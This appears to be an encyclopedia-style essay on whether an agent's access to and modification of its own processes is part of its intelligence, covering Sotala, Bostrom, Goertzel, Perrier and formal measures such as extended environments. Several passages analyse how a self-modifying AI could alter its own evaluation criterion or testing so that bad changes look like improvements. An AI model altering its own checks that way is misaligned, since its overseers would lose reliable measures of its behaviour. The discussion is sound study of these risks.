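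In a discussion of the essay, a critic asked whether any humans have general intelligence and, if so, why an AI that acquired it would not be much like a human. Ruthenis answered that nearly all humans have it, but that their brains limit its computing power and its ability to rewrite their instincts. For example, someone afraid of heights may know that a glass floor is safe and still be unable to turn off the fear. Exposure therapy may weaken the fear, but only indirectly.

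The critic asked why the same limits wouldn't apply to an early AI. The models of the time could not get more computing power or retrain their own weights unless people arranged it, and most humans in their position could not have done so either. This comparison supports the second view, which treats access as a feature of an agent's situation, because we wouldn't think a person in the model's place was any less intelligent for lacking access to the weights.

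Ruthenis replied that developers would keep training the AI, which would give the general-intelligence algorithm more computing power and more control over the rest of the model. The critic didn't see how training could do this with existing designs, unless something exotic happened, such as a network learning to use its own output as a programming language to control what it did next. Ruthenis then said that some ability to reprogram itself while running was probably close to necessary for artificial general intelligence.

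Ruthenis's essay describes general intelligence as something that generates new problem-solving routines, and Ruthenis thinks an AI that lost the ability to create them would no longer be general. On this account, general intelligence requires some write access, and only access beyond that minimum is separate from it.

In a footnote to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that restricting a mind's access to itself leaves its underlying intelligence intact. Ruthenis imagines an AI that can rewrite any of its mental routines, and a second AI that deletes the routine for programming perfectly in Python whenever the first tries to create it. Ruthenis says that the combined system is less general than the first AI alone, but not because it lacks any algorithmic ability, and that humans similarly have the full algorithm but can't write to certain regions of their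 minds. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has described an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms as "more general" than humans. Ruthenis considers this disagreement largely semantic.

Whether access to oneself is separate from intelligence depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the algorithm, the second AI only hinders it, but if the agent is the whole mind, the restriction makes it less general, as Ruthenis concedes. What people and AI systems accomplish depends on the whole mind, so the argument from permissions works best for an inner algorithm that nobody can test separately.

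### Editability among the advantages of digital minds

Writers who compare digital minds with biological ones often distinguish the ability to change a mind from the quality of its thinking. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) adopts Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence and contrasts it with optimization power. Optimization power is an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. Sotala treats self-improvement as a separate category of advantage from better hardware, easier cooperation and freedom from human biases. A digital mind with access to its source code could replace its algorithms with better ones, design new mental modules for particular subjects, or remove its tendency to get bored. It could also make thousands of copies of itself, try a different change on each, and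 delete the copies that got worse.

An upload, a hypothetical human mind copied into software, illustrates the separation. A perfectly copied mathematician would at first reason exactly as she had before, so she would be no more intelligent, but she might now be able to edit the software that produced her thoughts. As Sotala points out, she would also have to understand her own architecture well enough to know which changes made sense, and this could be harder for her than for an AI designed to be easy to understand. Her access to the software may be separate from her intelligence, but it is much less obvious that her understanding of it is.

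Sotala illustrates the gains from better algorithms with a production-planning benchmark, on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. But the example concerns improvements to programs in general, so it doesn't show whether a program gains anything by making the improvements itself.

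The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts reproduces the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. One of the software advantages is editability, which Bostrom illustrates with an experimenter who adds neurons to part of an emulated brain to see what happens. The change is made from outside, so a mind could be easy to edit and still have no access to itself.

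Bostrom treats editability as separate from the forms that superintelligence could take. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, a mind could be superintelligent by thinking faster than humans, by combining many smaller minds, or by doing intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. Editability helps to explain how digital minds might become superintelligent in these ways.

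The guide also distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. Fast minds and collective minds are good at different tasks, so their direct reach differs. But each could eventually create the other, so their indirect reach is the same. Similarly, one could say that the uploaded mathematician has the same direct reach as before but a greater indirect reach, because she may be able to turn herself into a better mathematician.

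Whether intelligence includes what an agent can do only after first acquiring the ability is an old question. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Under their formula, the mathematician's score would already include the benefit of any useful changes she was going to make. A defender of the second view can call her exactly as intelligent as before only by measuring intelligence by what she can do now or after a short period of learning.

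### Part of the ability, or a condition for showing it

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. This definition offers a way to ask whether an agent without access to its own processes is less intelligent or only unable to show its intelligence.

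Philosophers commonly say that a glass packed in soft material is still fragile, although the packing would stop it from breaking. A battery without a wire and a socket has no disposition to light bulbs, because essential parts are missing. The adjustable route-finder with its file locked resembles the packed glass, since it still has everything it needs to choose a better search depth. The plain program is more like the battery, because even with its file unlocked, it would have no code for reading the depth or choosing a new one. This suggests that permission is only needed to show the ability, while the code that uses the permission is part of the ability.

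Barack and Jaegle might not accept this conclusion, because they think intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They imagine Notto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to find his way around Manhattan. He would do much worse without the notebook, so they count it as part of the intelligent system. They propose that something outside the agent belongs to this system if the system can't perform the task without it and it is not also present across other types of task. The second condition excludes oxygen, which Notto needs for everything he does.

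Oddly, this rule gives the least reason to count the broadest self-access as part of intelligence. Permission to change a search depth would count as part of the intelligent system, like the notebook, because it matters for planning routes and little else. But if an agent could rewrite any of its processes, that permission would be background, like oxygen, because it could matter for every task.

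Barack and Jaegle apply their rule only to things outside the agent, and they don't claim that it settles every case. Their minimal agent is a policy and the apparatus that carries it out. This includes the route-finder's search procedure but not the administrator's lock. Whatever prevents people from rewriting their instincts is harder to place, because it is part of the same brain that does the thinking.

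Their account also challenges an assumption of the second view. They accept that, by some measure of how well he navigates, Notto is more intelligent with his notebook than without it, but they deny that a single scale can rank agents across different tasks and contexts. If they are right, no two agents are equally intelligent in general. Two agents can only perform equally well at certain tasks under certain conditions, and giving one of them access to its own processes changes the conditions.

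### The objection from working memory

The argument from permissions assumes that an agent's equipment is separate from its intelligence. Working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, is a counterexample. Bostrom puts its capacity in humans at no more than four or five chunks of information. That is a limit on equipment, yet the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test, measures working memory as one of five key areas, alongside fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning and visual-spatial processing. Bostrom's list of digital advantages includes larger working memories as well as editability, so an item can be on that list and still be part of intelligence.

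Extra memory also raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. They describe an environment that rewards an agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. A simple program that keeps statistics only on its current observation and action can't discover this pattern. A second program learns in the same way but keeps statistics covering the last two steps, so it can learn to alternate. It gets a higher universal intelligence score, although the two programs differ only in memory. An administrator could produce the same difference by capping a program's memory. If access to oneself were a separate dimension because an administrator can grant or withdraw it, memory would be one too.

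A defender can reply that working memory contributes to almost every kind of thinking. People who do well on one type of mental test also tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern as the general factor, $g$, and it gives them a reason to group working memory with other mental abilities. Researchers would have to measure self-access to find out whether it follows the same pattern, because the fact that it is a permission doesn't settle the question.

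Ruthenis can answer more simply by excluding working memory from general intelligence too. The essay likens differences in computing power between equally general minds to differences in $g$ and working memory between people. This answer is consistent, but it makes the second view much less interesting. Two people could be equally intelligent in this sense despite a large difference in $g$, so most of what intelligence tests measure would be separate from intelligence, just as self-access is.

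A better reply is that working memory helps an agent with its current problem, whereas rewriting a learning mechanism mainly affects how it handles later ones. An agent that can rewrite its learning mechanism may therefore perform no better today than one that can't. This is a good reason to treat deep self-modification separately from present intelligence, but it doesn't apply to shallower access. The adjustable route-finder, for example, can lower its search depth during a drive so that it chooses its next turn in time. Since this access helps with the current problem just as working memory does, there is little reason to exclude it from a test that counts working memory.

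## The view that changing oneself is an ordinary skill

On the third view, an agent that changes its own processes is doing programming or research, and the only unusual thing is that it is working on itself. Definitions of intelligence don't mention bicycle repair, because an agent that can learn and solve problems in general can learn to repair bicycles. Likewise, they don't need to mention self-modification. The agent does need read and write access to its own processes, but its skill is in using that access well.

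The adjustable route-finder therefore has one skill that the plain one lacks. This skill makes it more intelligent only in the way that any useful skill would, and the ability to read roadwork notices might have added just as much to its intelligence.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent has to reason about itself "as just another physical system", which is one reason to treat the self as an object among others. If the agent can already study and alter physical systems, it is not obvious why it would need a separate faculty to study and alter itself. But the survey lists this kind of reasoning among the obstacles, partly because an agent's parts can work against each other.

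### Fixed machinery and learned content

Informally, ordinary learning changes the knowledge that a mind's program uses, while self-programming changes the program. Goertzel found this distinction hard to make precise, and explains why with two imaginary systems. System B has ten built-in cognitive processes that create and share knowledge. System A has almost nothing built in except a simple operating system, on which separate cognitive agents run and adapt to one another. Suppose somebody loads A with ten agents that closely match B's ten processes. If B improves one of its processes, it has reprogrammed itself, because the process is part of its machinery. The same improvement to the matching agent in A counts only as learning, because the agent is part of A's content.

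The same ambiguity arises in OpenCog, an AI architecture that Goertzel helped design. Its engineers could write an inference process in C++, as part of the underlying software, or in a Lisp-like language called Combo. In 2011 OpenCog could not change its C++ code by learning, but the developers planned to let it import that code, reason about it and recompile itself. Goertzel argues that once OpenCog could do this, rewriting the process in C++ would be fundamentally the same as rewriting it in Combo. The remaining differences were practical, such as Combo being slower and lacking a good debugger.

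If Goertzel is right, a definition of intelligence that required self-programming would count an improvement toward B's intelligence but not A's, only because their designers drew the line between machinery and content in different places. But the example doesn't affect the distinction between reflexive and blind change. A might improve its agent by trial and error, without representing itself, while B might first work out what was wrong with its process. A supporter of the first view can give up the line between machinery and content and still hold that reflexive change is part of intelligence.

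Goertzel wanted a definition that would apply to any architecture, and so made self-programming a matter of degree. A feature of a system is "intelligence-critical" to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. For a feature $x$ over a period $T$, the definition is roughly:

$$\text{self-programming}(x;T) = \text{amount of learning about}(x;T) \times \text{intelligence-criticality}(x;T)$$

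The amount of learning is how much $x$ has changed in a way that is associated with higher intelligence. One could estimate it by comparing similar systems in which $x$ did and did not change in that way. Goertzel notes that self-programming can also make a system less intelligent, but excludes those cases from the definition.

Suppose the adjustable route-finder learns as much about its own search depth as about the traffic on Mill Street, say 0.5 for each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the street has a criticality of 0.02 and the search depth has a criticality of 0.6, multiplying the amount learned by the criticality gives 0.01 for the street and 0.3 for the search depth. The program did the same kind of thing both times, but to objects of very different importance. The third view holds that this is true of self-modification in general.

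A supporter of the second view could also use the formula as Goertzel suggests, to describe a whole system by picking one of its acts of learning at random and asking how critical the affected features are. Two equally intelligent systems could get different results, so this is in a sense a separate dimension from intelligence. But it describes what a system tends to learn about, not how well the system can observe or change itself. In the simplest version, a heat sensor that happened to cut the search depth at useful moments would count, even though the change would happen without the system observing itself.

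Goertzel remained ambivalent about whether self-programming is an important concept for general AI. He thought the key question was whether a system needs special mechanisms to learn its most critical features or can use the ones it uses to learn everything else. OpenCog's designers assumed it could use the same ones.

### Special routine or ordinary task

In a 2018 online discussion, participants debated a proposal that an AI which repeatedly improved itself would need something like a mathematical proof that each change was safe. One participant doubted this, and expected developers to build a system that could learn and perform general tasks, including improving itself. Such a system would understand how its parts fit together and realize that a bad change might impair its ability to fix later problems, so it would try the change on a copy first. The participant was more pessimistic about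 a dedicated protocol for self-modification, which would probably be either too lax to stop harmful changes or so strict that it blocked every change.

A critic answered that AI developers already make changes with few checks. They train neural networks by gradient descent, the usual optimization method, and the critic expected them to try bolder methods with equally few checks. The first participant counted gradient descent as self-modification only if the system itself had learned when to run it and which data to use.

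The critic's better argument was that reasoning correctly about self-modification might take a complicated theory, and that a general reasoner might become able to change itself before it realized it needed one. Suppose an AI considers a change that it believes will affect only its actions. It expects that if the results are bad, it will be disappointed and undo the change. But the change also alters what disappoints it, so it is satisfied with the bad results. The first participant thought this AI was less sensible than a person. This participant was highly confident of being able to make a better human, given a tool for modifying humans, a reasonable understanding of it and the chance to run tests.

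A need for special theory doesn't refute the third view, because bridge-building needs special theory too, and a capable learner can study it. The third view predicts that an agent that is good at improving other complex systems will be about as good at improving itself, given the same access and information. The critic's example suggests why it might not be. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge, but an agent that has damaged its own judgment may be unable to recognize the damage.

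### When an edit damages the editor

A programmer who breaks a program can usually repair it, but an agent that breaks its own repair process may be unable to fix itself. Suppose the adjustable route-finder can reset its search depth only between searches. Its last search, at depth 6, took forty seconds. It tries to reduce the depth to 5, but a bug makes it write 15. Every extra junction triples the number of sequences, so the next search will take about nine days, and the program can't correct the mistake until the search ends. A similar error in its traffic data would probably have caused one bad turn.

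Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built to discover its own rules of thumb, shows both the benefits and the risks of this kind of openness. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, it easily won a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of ships. It designed its fleet on principles it had discovered itself, with some help from Lenat. Eurisko could also modify its own control loop, because Lenat had represented the loop as a set of concepts in the program's knowledge base. This makes it similar to Goertzel's system A. But the critic in the 2018 discussion recalled that Eurisko could also give itself a sort of cancer, and that its programmer had to notice when it had stopped working and restart it.

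A change to what Koch calls the evaluation criterion is harder to notice than a dead program, because everything can keep running smoothly. Suppose the route-finder could also rewrite its rule for scoring routes, and it replaced travel time with the number of turns. Its journeys would get slower, but all its later checks would show an improvement because they would count turns. If it had made the same edit to another program, it could still have judged the results by travel time.

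### What has to stay fixed

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that every modification depends on something outside it. To say that a system has changed, rather than been replaced, we need something that stays the same by which to recognize it. Perrier calls this a "supplement", borrowing the philosopher Jacques Derrida's term. For ordinary software, one such supplement is source control, the record that developers keep of successive versions. For people, it is the continuity of their bodies and social lives. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine follows the same principle, since the part that builds the new machine copies a description without rewriting it during construction.

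Perrier calls self-modification weak when it leaves in place the structure that makes the system the same system. Strong self-modification also changes that structure, including the system's model of itself and the tests it uses to tell its own features apart. Perrier argues that whether the later system is the same as the earlier one then depends on what one chooses to hold fixed. Perrier thinks that common ideas of superintelligence imply strong self-modification. If so, it is unclear what people mean when they say that a superintelligent system would keep its values.

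Perrier expresses this in algebra by representing the parts of a system as vectors and using three operators, which are rules for turning one vector into another. $\hat{U}$ updates the system, $\hat{D}$ labels its parts, and $\hat{R}$ builds the system's description of itself from those labels. The commutator $[\hat{U},\hat{D}] = \hat{U}\hat{D} - \hat{D}\hat{U}$ is zero if updating and labeling give the same result in either order.

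Consider a system with two parts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which $\hat{D}$ multiplies by the labels 1 and 2, and an update that exchanges them. Labeling $s_1$ first leaves it as $s_1$, and the exchange turns it into $s_2$. Exchanging first turns $s_1$ into $s_2$, and labeling then gives $2s_2$. The results differ, so the update has disturbed the distinctions between the parts. Perrier proves that, barring special cancellations, any self-description built from the labels inherits the problem. For a state $s$, the gap between the system's new description of itself and its old description carried through the update is

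$$\hat{R}\hat{U}s - \hat{U}\hat{R}s = -[\hat{U},\hat{R}]s.$$

Perrier compares this to the liar paradox, the sentence "this sentence is false", but an outdated description is a much milder problem than a contradiction. Exchanging the two parts already meets Perrier's definition of strong self-modification, and the note "parts exchanged" would be enough to correct the labels. Perrier could fairly answer that the note is itself a supplement, because it lies outside the exchange. The argument supports the claim that self-modification needs a fixed point of reference much better than it supports the claim that an agent would have trouble finding one.

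Perrier's argument that a superintelligence would lack any fixed supplement relies on it being able to change every part of itself. But an agent with that ability could still change its parts one at a time, and as Koch noted, a standard has to stay fixed only while the agent is using it to judge. Perrier says that existing self-modifying systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, do keep a fixed part. Whether an agent is still the same agent after a change is also a separate question from how capable it is. Passengers want to know whether the altered route-finder gets them home sooner, and most won't care whether it is still the same program.

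### Testing on copies

An agent that can copy itself can easily keep something fixed by trying each edit on a copy, as Sotala suggested, and leaving the original alone until it has seen the results. A copy of the route-finder with a search depth of 15 would fail to answer in time, and the original, still at depth 6, would discard it. Copying makes self-modification much like modifying another program, and software can copy itself much more easily than people can. As the critic in the 2018 discussion pointed out, a person who used a dial to raise their own IQ might also raise their risk of brain cancer.

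Goertzel likewise suggests that a system should learn which of its features are most critical, so that it can back itself up before changing them. Its designers may not be able to tell it which features these are, because it could develop processes of its own that become more fundamental to its thinking than anything the programmers wrote.

Tests on copies can miss faults, and an agent that designs its own tests will bring its own blind spots to them. Engineers have this problem with everything they work on, but when an agent changes itself, a missed fault becomes part of the system that designs the next test. If each accepted change independently had a 1% chance of hiding a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault after 100 changes would be about 63%.

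In an earlier online discussion of this problem, one participant noted that the total risk can stay small if the risk of each change falls quickly enough. With a 1% risk for the first change, 0.1% for the second and so on, the total would stay below 2% forever. Another participant doubted that the risks would fall like that without an implausible amount of outside help. An agent that gets better at testing might lower some of the risk itself, unless the hidden fault is in its testing.

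Changes to the evaluation criterion are harder to test in this way. The original can run a copy that minimizes turns, but it will score the copy by travel time and probably reject it. This helps protect against accidental changes to the criterion, but it would also block an improvement if the passengers cared more about a smooth ride than a fast one. The original could recognize that improvement only by consulting a further standard, such as what the passengers say they want.

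This part of the objection still holds, because skill requires a standard of success, and here the agent is changing that standard. This part doesn't apply to changes in search depth, strategy or learning method, which an agent can judge by its existing goals.

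## Whether a formal measure of intelligence can register self-knowledge

Legg and Hutter's measure gives two agents the same score if they act alike, regardless of what each knows about itself. This is because it adds up an agent's performance across environments that respond only to what the agent does. Researchers have since proposed environments that also respond to what an agent would do in hypothetical situations, and others that contain the agent's own program and can change it.

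### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent needs some self-reflection to do well, on average, across many "extended environments", which can run a copy of the agent and respond to what the copy does. The paper introduces the idea with an obstacle course where spikes shoot up whenever you step on a certain button. After a few attempts, you would learn to avoid the button. In the extended version, there is no button, and the spikes shoot up if you would have stepped on one had it been there. They would seem random to an agent that considered only what had actually happened.

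An ordinary environment $\mu$ computes the next percept from the history $h$ alone, as $\mu(h)$. An extended environment also uses the agent's policy, as $\mu(\pi, h)$, so its response can depend on what $\pi$ would do after any history, including one that could never occur. The agent still receives percepts and chooses actions, so the test works on existing agents. Rewinding an ordinary environment and running the agent along a second path would not be equivalent, because the agent would remember the first and might act differently.

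The self-reflection measure is Legg and Hutter's formula with a larger set of environments:

$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum now covers every computable extended environment in which an agent's total reward always lies between −1 and 1. It still includes ordinary environments, since these are extended environments that don't use their access to the agent.

Alexander and colleagues prove that agents with identical actual behavior can earn different rewards in an extended environment. One such environment begins by running a copy of the agent on an invented history in which the agent made an observation $o$, took an action $b$ and observed $o$ again, with no reward either time. If the copy next takes a different action, $a$, the agent receives an initial reward of 1, and otherwise 0. All later rewards are 0.

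Agent $\pi_1$ always takes action $a$. Agent $\pi_2$ does too, except after that invented history, when it takes $b$. Neither agent takes $b$ as its first action, so the invented history never occurs for either, and nobody watching could tell them apart. They earn the same rewards in every ordinary environment, but in this one $V_\mu^{\pi_1} = 1$ and $V_\mu^{\pi_2} = 0$.

To show that the totals can also differ, the proof uses an unusual programming language for measuring complexity that gives this environment almost all the weight. In a more natural language, other environments that reward $b$ after the same invented history might cancel much of the difference.

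The two agents score the same on a measure of intelligence and differently on a measure of self-reflection, but neither reflects on anything. One follows a single rule, and the other follows the same rule with an exception that never applies. The proof therefore shows that hypothetical behavior can affect a score, but not that self-knowledge can, so it supports the second view less than it seems to.

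The formula also ignores how an agent arrives at its hypothetical behavior. By definition, an extended environment must respond in the same way to every program that computes the same policy. A self-examining agent and an enormous table of actions therefore still get the same score in extended environments, provided they also behave the same way on histories that could never occur.

Practical versions of these tests can examine more of an agent's internal workings. Alexander and colleagues published a library of extended environments that receive the agent's code and can build altered copies of it. One environment runs a copy with half the agent's learning rate, the setting that controls how much each experience changes its estimates, and rewards the agent for acting as the copy does. Another, which they describe in an early version of the paper, counts the computing steps the agent takes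 before it acts and rewards quick responses. They note there that the formal definition does not cover the learning-rate test, so that test needs this practical setup.

### The tempting button

In one extended environment, an agent visits a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent earns 1 point for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead runs a copy of the agent in the same situation with a button added. The agent loses 1 point if the copy pushes the button and earns 1 if it doesn't.

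An agent that always pushes averages $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times (-1) = -0.5$ points per turn, while one that never pushes averages $0.25 \times (-1) + 0.75 \times 1 = +0.5$. The best policy is therefore never to push, even in rooms where pushing would earn a point.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 turns each, and repeated the test five times. Q-learning averaged −0.449 points per turn. The other three, which use neural networks, averaged −0.467 (DQN), −0.498 (A2C) and −0.242 (PPO). An agent that pushes a fraction $p$ of the time averages $0.5 - p$, so the four algorithms pushed roughly 95%, 97%, nearly 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. An agent that decided whether to push by tossing a coin would have averaged about 0, a higher score than any of the four.

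A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) helps explain the failure. It concerns learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action would earn more while the policy stays the same. Never pushing isn't ratifiable, because in a room with a button, pushing earns 2 points more than not pushing, whatever the agent's policy. The theorem applies to Q-learning and DQN. It doesn't cover A2C and PPO, which adjust their policies more directly, but they too make actions that lead to more reward more likely.

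Other environments that simulate the agent are easy for the same learners. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to leave the transparent one. Alexander and colleagues built a version in which the predictor runs a copy of the agent, and standard learners quickly learned to take only the opaque box without knowing how the environment worked. Because the copy makes the same choice as the agent, learners can discover by trial and error that taking only the opaque box always yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000.

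Bell and colleagues analyze a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows only how likely the agent is to take each option. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 points more than taking one, even though always taking one box earns 10 points and always taking both earns 5. A value-based learner that explores enough cannot settle on the better policy. Whether an agent needs to know about itself therefore depends on whether the reward for a hypothetical action reliably follows the matching real action. It does in the easy version of Newcomb's problem, but not with the tempting button, where the penalty arrives in a different room from the push.

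An agent can avoid this trap by accounting for how the world responds to its policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learner that considers a set of possible models of its environment and maximizes the reward it expects in the worst case. It finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. Its models allow rewards to depend on its own policy, which is a limited kind of self-knowledge. However, its designers supplied a description of the type of environment it faced.

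### The Reality Check

Alexander and colleagues also describe a way to modify any agent, which they call the Reality Check. Before acting, the modified agent goes through its history and checks whether it would have taken each of the actions recorded there. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it freezes and keeps repeating the action it would take at the very start. In symbols, with percepts $x_i$ and actions $y_i$,

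$$\pi_{RC}(x_1y_1\ldots x_n) = \begin{cases} \pi(x_1y_1\ldots x_n) & \text{if } \pi_{RC} \text{ would have taken every } y_i \\ \pi(x_1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A real history contains only the agent's own actions, so the check always succeeds and the agent never freezes. The agent therefore interacts with any ordinary environment exactly as before and gets the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure. The only difference is in how copies of it behave when they run on histories it would never have produced.

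One of the library's environments illustrates how this can help. The agent earns 1 point if it acts as it would have done had all its past rewards been zero, and loses 1 point otherwise. An ordinary learner struggles because its choices depend on its rewards, so a copy of it that is shown only zero rewards keeps acting differently. The modified agent's copy soon finds an action in the altered history that it would not have taken without the rewards, and freezes on one action. The environment then rewards that action, which the learner can discover by trial and error.

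Alexander and colleagues combined this environment with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The player effectively has two joysticks of different colors that work identically, and is penalized for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been zero. DQN and PPO each played 10,000 episodes with and without the Reality Check, in ten repetitions, and the Reality Check significantly improved both. It also improved both when CartPole was combined with the learning-rate test.

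In the early version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues report a broader test on 25 extended environments. They paired each environment with an opposite in which every reward changes sign, so an agent that ignores its surroundings scores zero overall. "Simple" in the table is a program that takes the first action it has never been punished for taking in response to the current observation.

| Agent | Original score | Score with Reality Check |
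|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The Reality Check raised the scores of all four standard learners, but Simple, which has no representation of itself, scored higher than all of them. In a revised version, Alexander and colleagues attribute Simple's success to the library's lack of sophistication. Simple would probably do worse in harder environments, and CartPole is a step toward these. For now, a high score on these tests is poor evidence of self-reflection.

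Whether the Reality Check makes an agent more self-reflective is also doubtful. Alexander and colleagues argue that it does, because an agent has to put itself in its earlier self's position to check what it would have done. The modified agent does consult its own policy, so it has a form of read access. But it gains points because its copies become easier to predict, and it doesn't need to understand why. A lookup table with the same responses would gain as much without checking anything. The Reality Check also makes no difference in the tempting button case, because the environment alters only the latest observation. Every action in the copy's history is still one the agent would have taken, so the copy never freezes.

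The Reality Check also does not help in every environment. For example, an environment could punish any agent whose copies freeze. Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived and expect a natural weighting to give them little influence, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what makes a weighting natural.

A different modification uses self-knowledge more directly. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, imagine a video game whose guards can see the player but are penalized for acting differently from how they would act if the player were invisible. They propose adding to each of a guard's observations the action it would take with the player erased, which makes the guard's own hypothetical behavior an input to its decision. They argue informally that this should help the guard learn, but they do not test it.

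A modified guard works out notes for itself, but the environment could provably add those notes to a guard's observations instead. An unmodified guard that receives the annotated observations takes the same actions and earns the same rewards. An agent that examines itself therefore gets the same score as one that is told the result, and the difference between them depends on where one draws the system boundary.

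### Scoring what an agent knows

A measure could avoid this problem by scoring knowledge instead of behavior. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) considers agents that take no actions and only derive theorems. The measure uses ordinals, which continue the count 0, 1, 2 and so on past infinity with $\omega$, then $\omega + 1$. A computer program can represent many of these numbers, and finding programs for larger ones takes increasing ingenuity. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal at least as large as every ordinal for which it knows a program.

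Alexander proves that if one agent knows another's complete code and also knows that all the other's beliefs are true, the first must be more intelligent. So no agent, however intelligent on this measure, can know both things about itself, since it would have to be more intelligent than itself. The result concerns idealized agents that know all the logical consequences of what they know, and it does not rule out the partial self-knowledge that would let a route-finder detect that its search is slow.

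### When the environment runs the agent

An agent in the real world needs time to think, and the computer it thinks with can break. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that Legg and Hutter's measure ignores both facts. AIXI, which gets the highest score, would compute forever without acting. In Stuart Russell's earlier notion of bounded optimality, an agent runs on a particular machine for a fixed time at each step and takes a default action if it hasn't finished, but the world still cannot damage or alter its program.

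Orseau and Ring remove this separation in two stages. They first place the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines the actual one, which may be the proposed version, a damaged one or one that somebody has improved. In the second stage, the environment also carries out the agent's computation, so the agent becomes like the contents of one tape in a larger machine. Actions and observations no longer need separate symbols, because both are changes in the shared world.

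The best agent in this setting is the initial program $\pi_1$, no longer than $l$ bits, with the highest value:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of that state given all the earlier ones, $\pi_{<t}$. The utility function $u$ scores the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on time $t$. The formula adds up a program's expected utility from the moment its designers start it. The length limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later.

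Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent begins as a pattern in a small square, and utility is 1 as long as one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart is likely to last longest, and the agent may have to learn about its surroundings to avoid being hit.

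This value reflects several things that Legg and Hutter's leaves out. If the route-finder searches for forty seconds, traffic keeps moving during that time, so the adjustable program benefits from being able to shorten its search. The enormous table no longer scores the same as the agent that thinks, because it would exceed the length limit. An agent that lets its computer be destroyed loses whatever it would have achieved afterwards. An agent can also gain by anticipating changes that others will make to it, such as new sensors or more efficient code.

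But the formula doesn't distinguish changes an agent makes to itself from changes others make to it. Suppose engineers reset the plain route-finder's search depth whenever traffic builds up. If they do this as well as the adjustable program does it for itself, the two programs can have the same value, since both are equally successful in their own circumstances. Orseau and Ring observe that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear once the two interact.

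Orseau and Ring also leave open how much self-knowledge the best agent has. An embedded agent changes the world by calculating the effects of its actions, so its predictions have to account for the calculation itself. Orseau and Ring don't require agents to solve this problem. They compare agents by value, and the best agent deals with self-reference only to the extent that doing so increases its value. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, self-access counts only through its results.

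No agent can score highest in every environment that contains its code, because such an environment can give that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum. Any ranking of agents therefore depends on $\rho$, the assumed behavior of the world, and Orseau and Ring say that we know far too little about it.

Later work scores an embedded agent on how well it keeps learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, define an agent's interactivity as

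$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future behavior}) - K(\text{future behavior} \mid \text{past behavior}),$$

where behavior includes both what the agent observes and what it does, and $K$ is again Kolmogorov complexity, with the past behavior supplied to the program in the second term. An agent that repeats one action scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores close to zero, since its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires behavior that is complex but predictable from experience.

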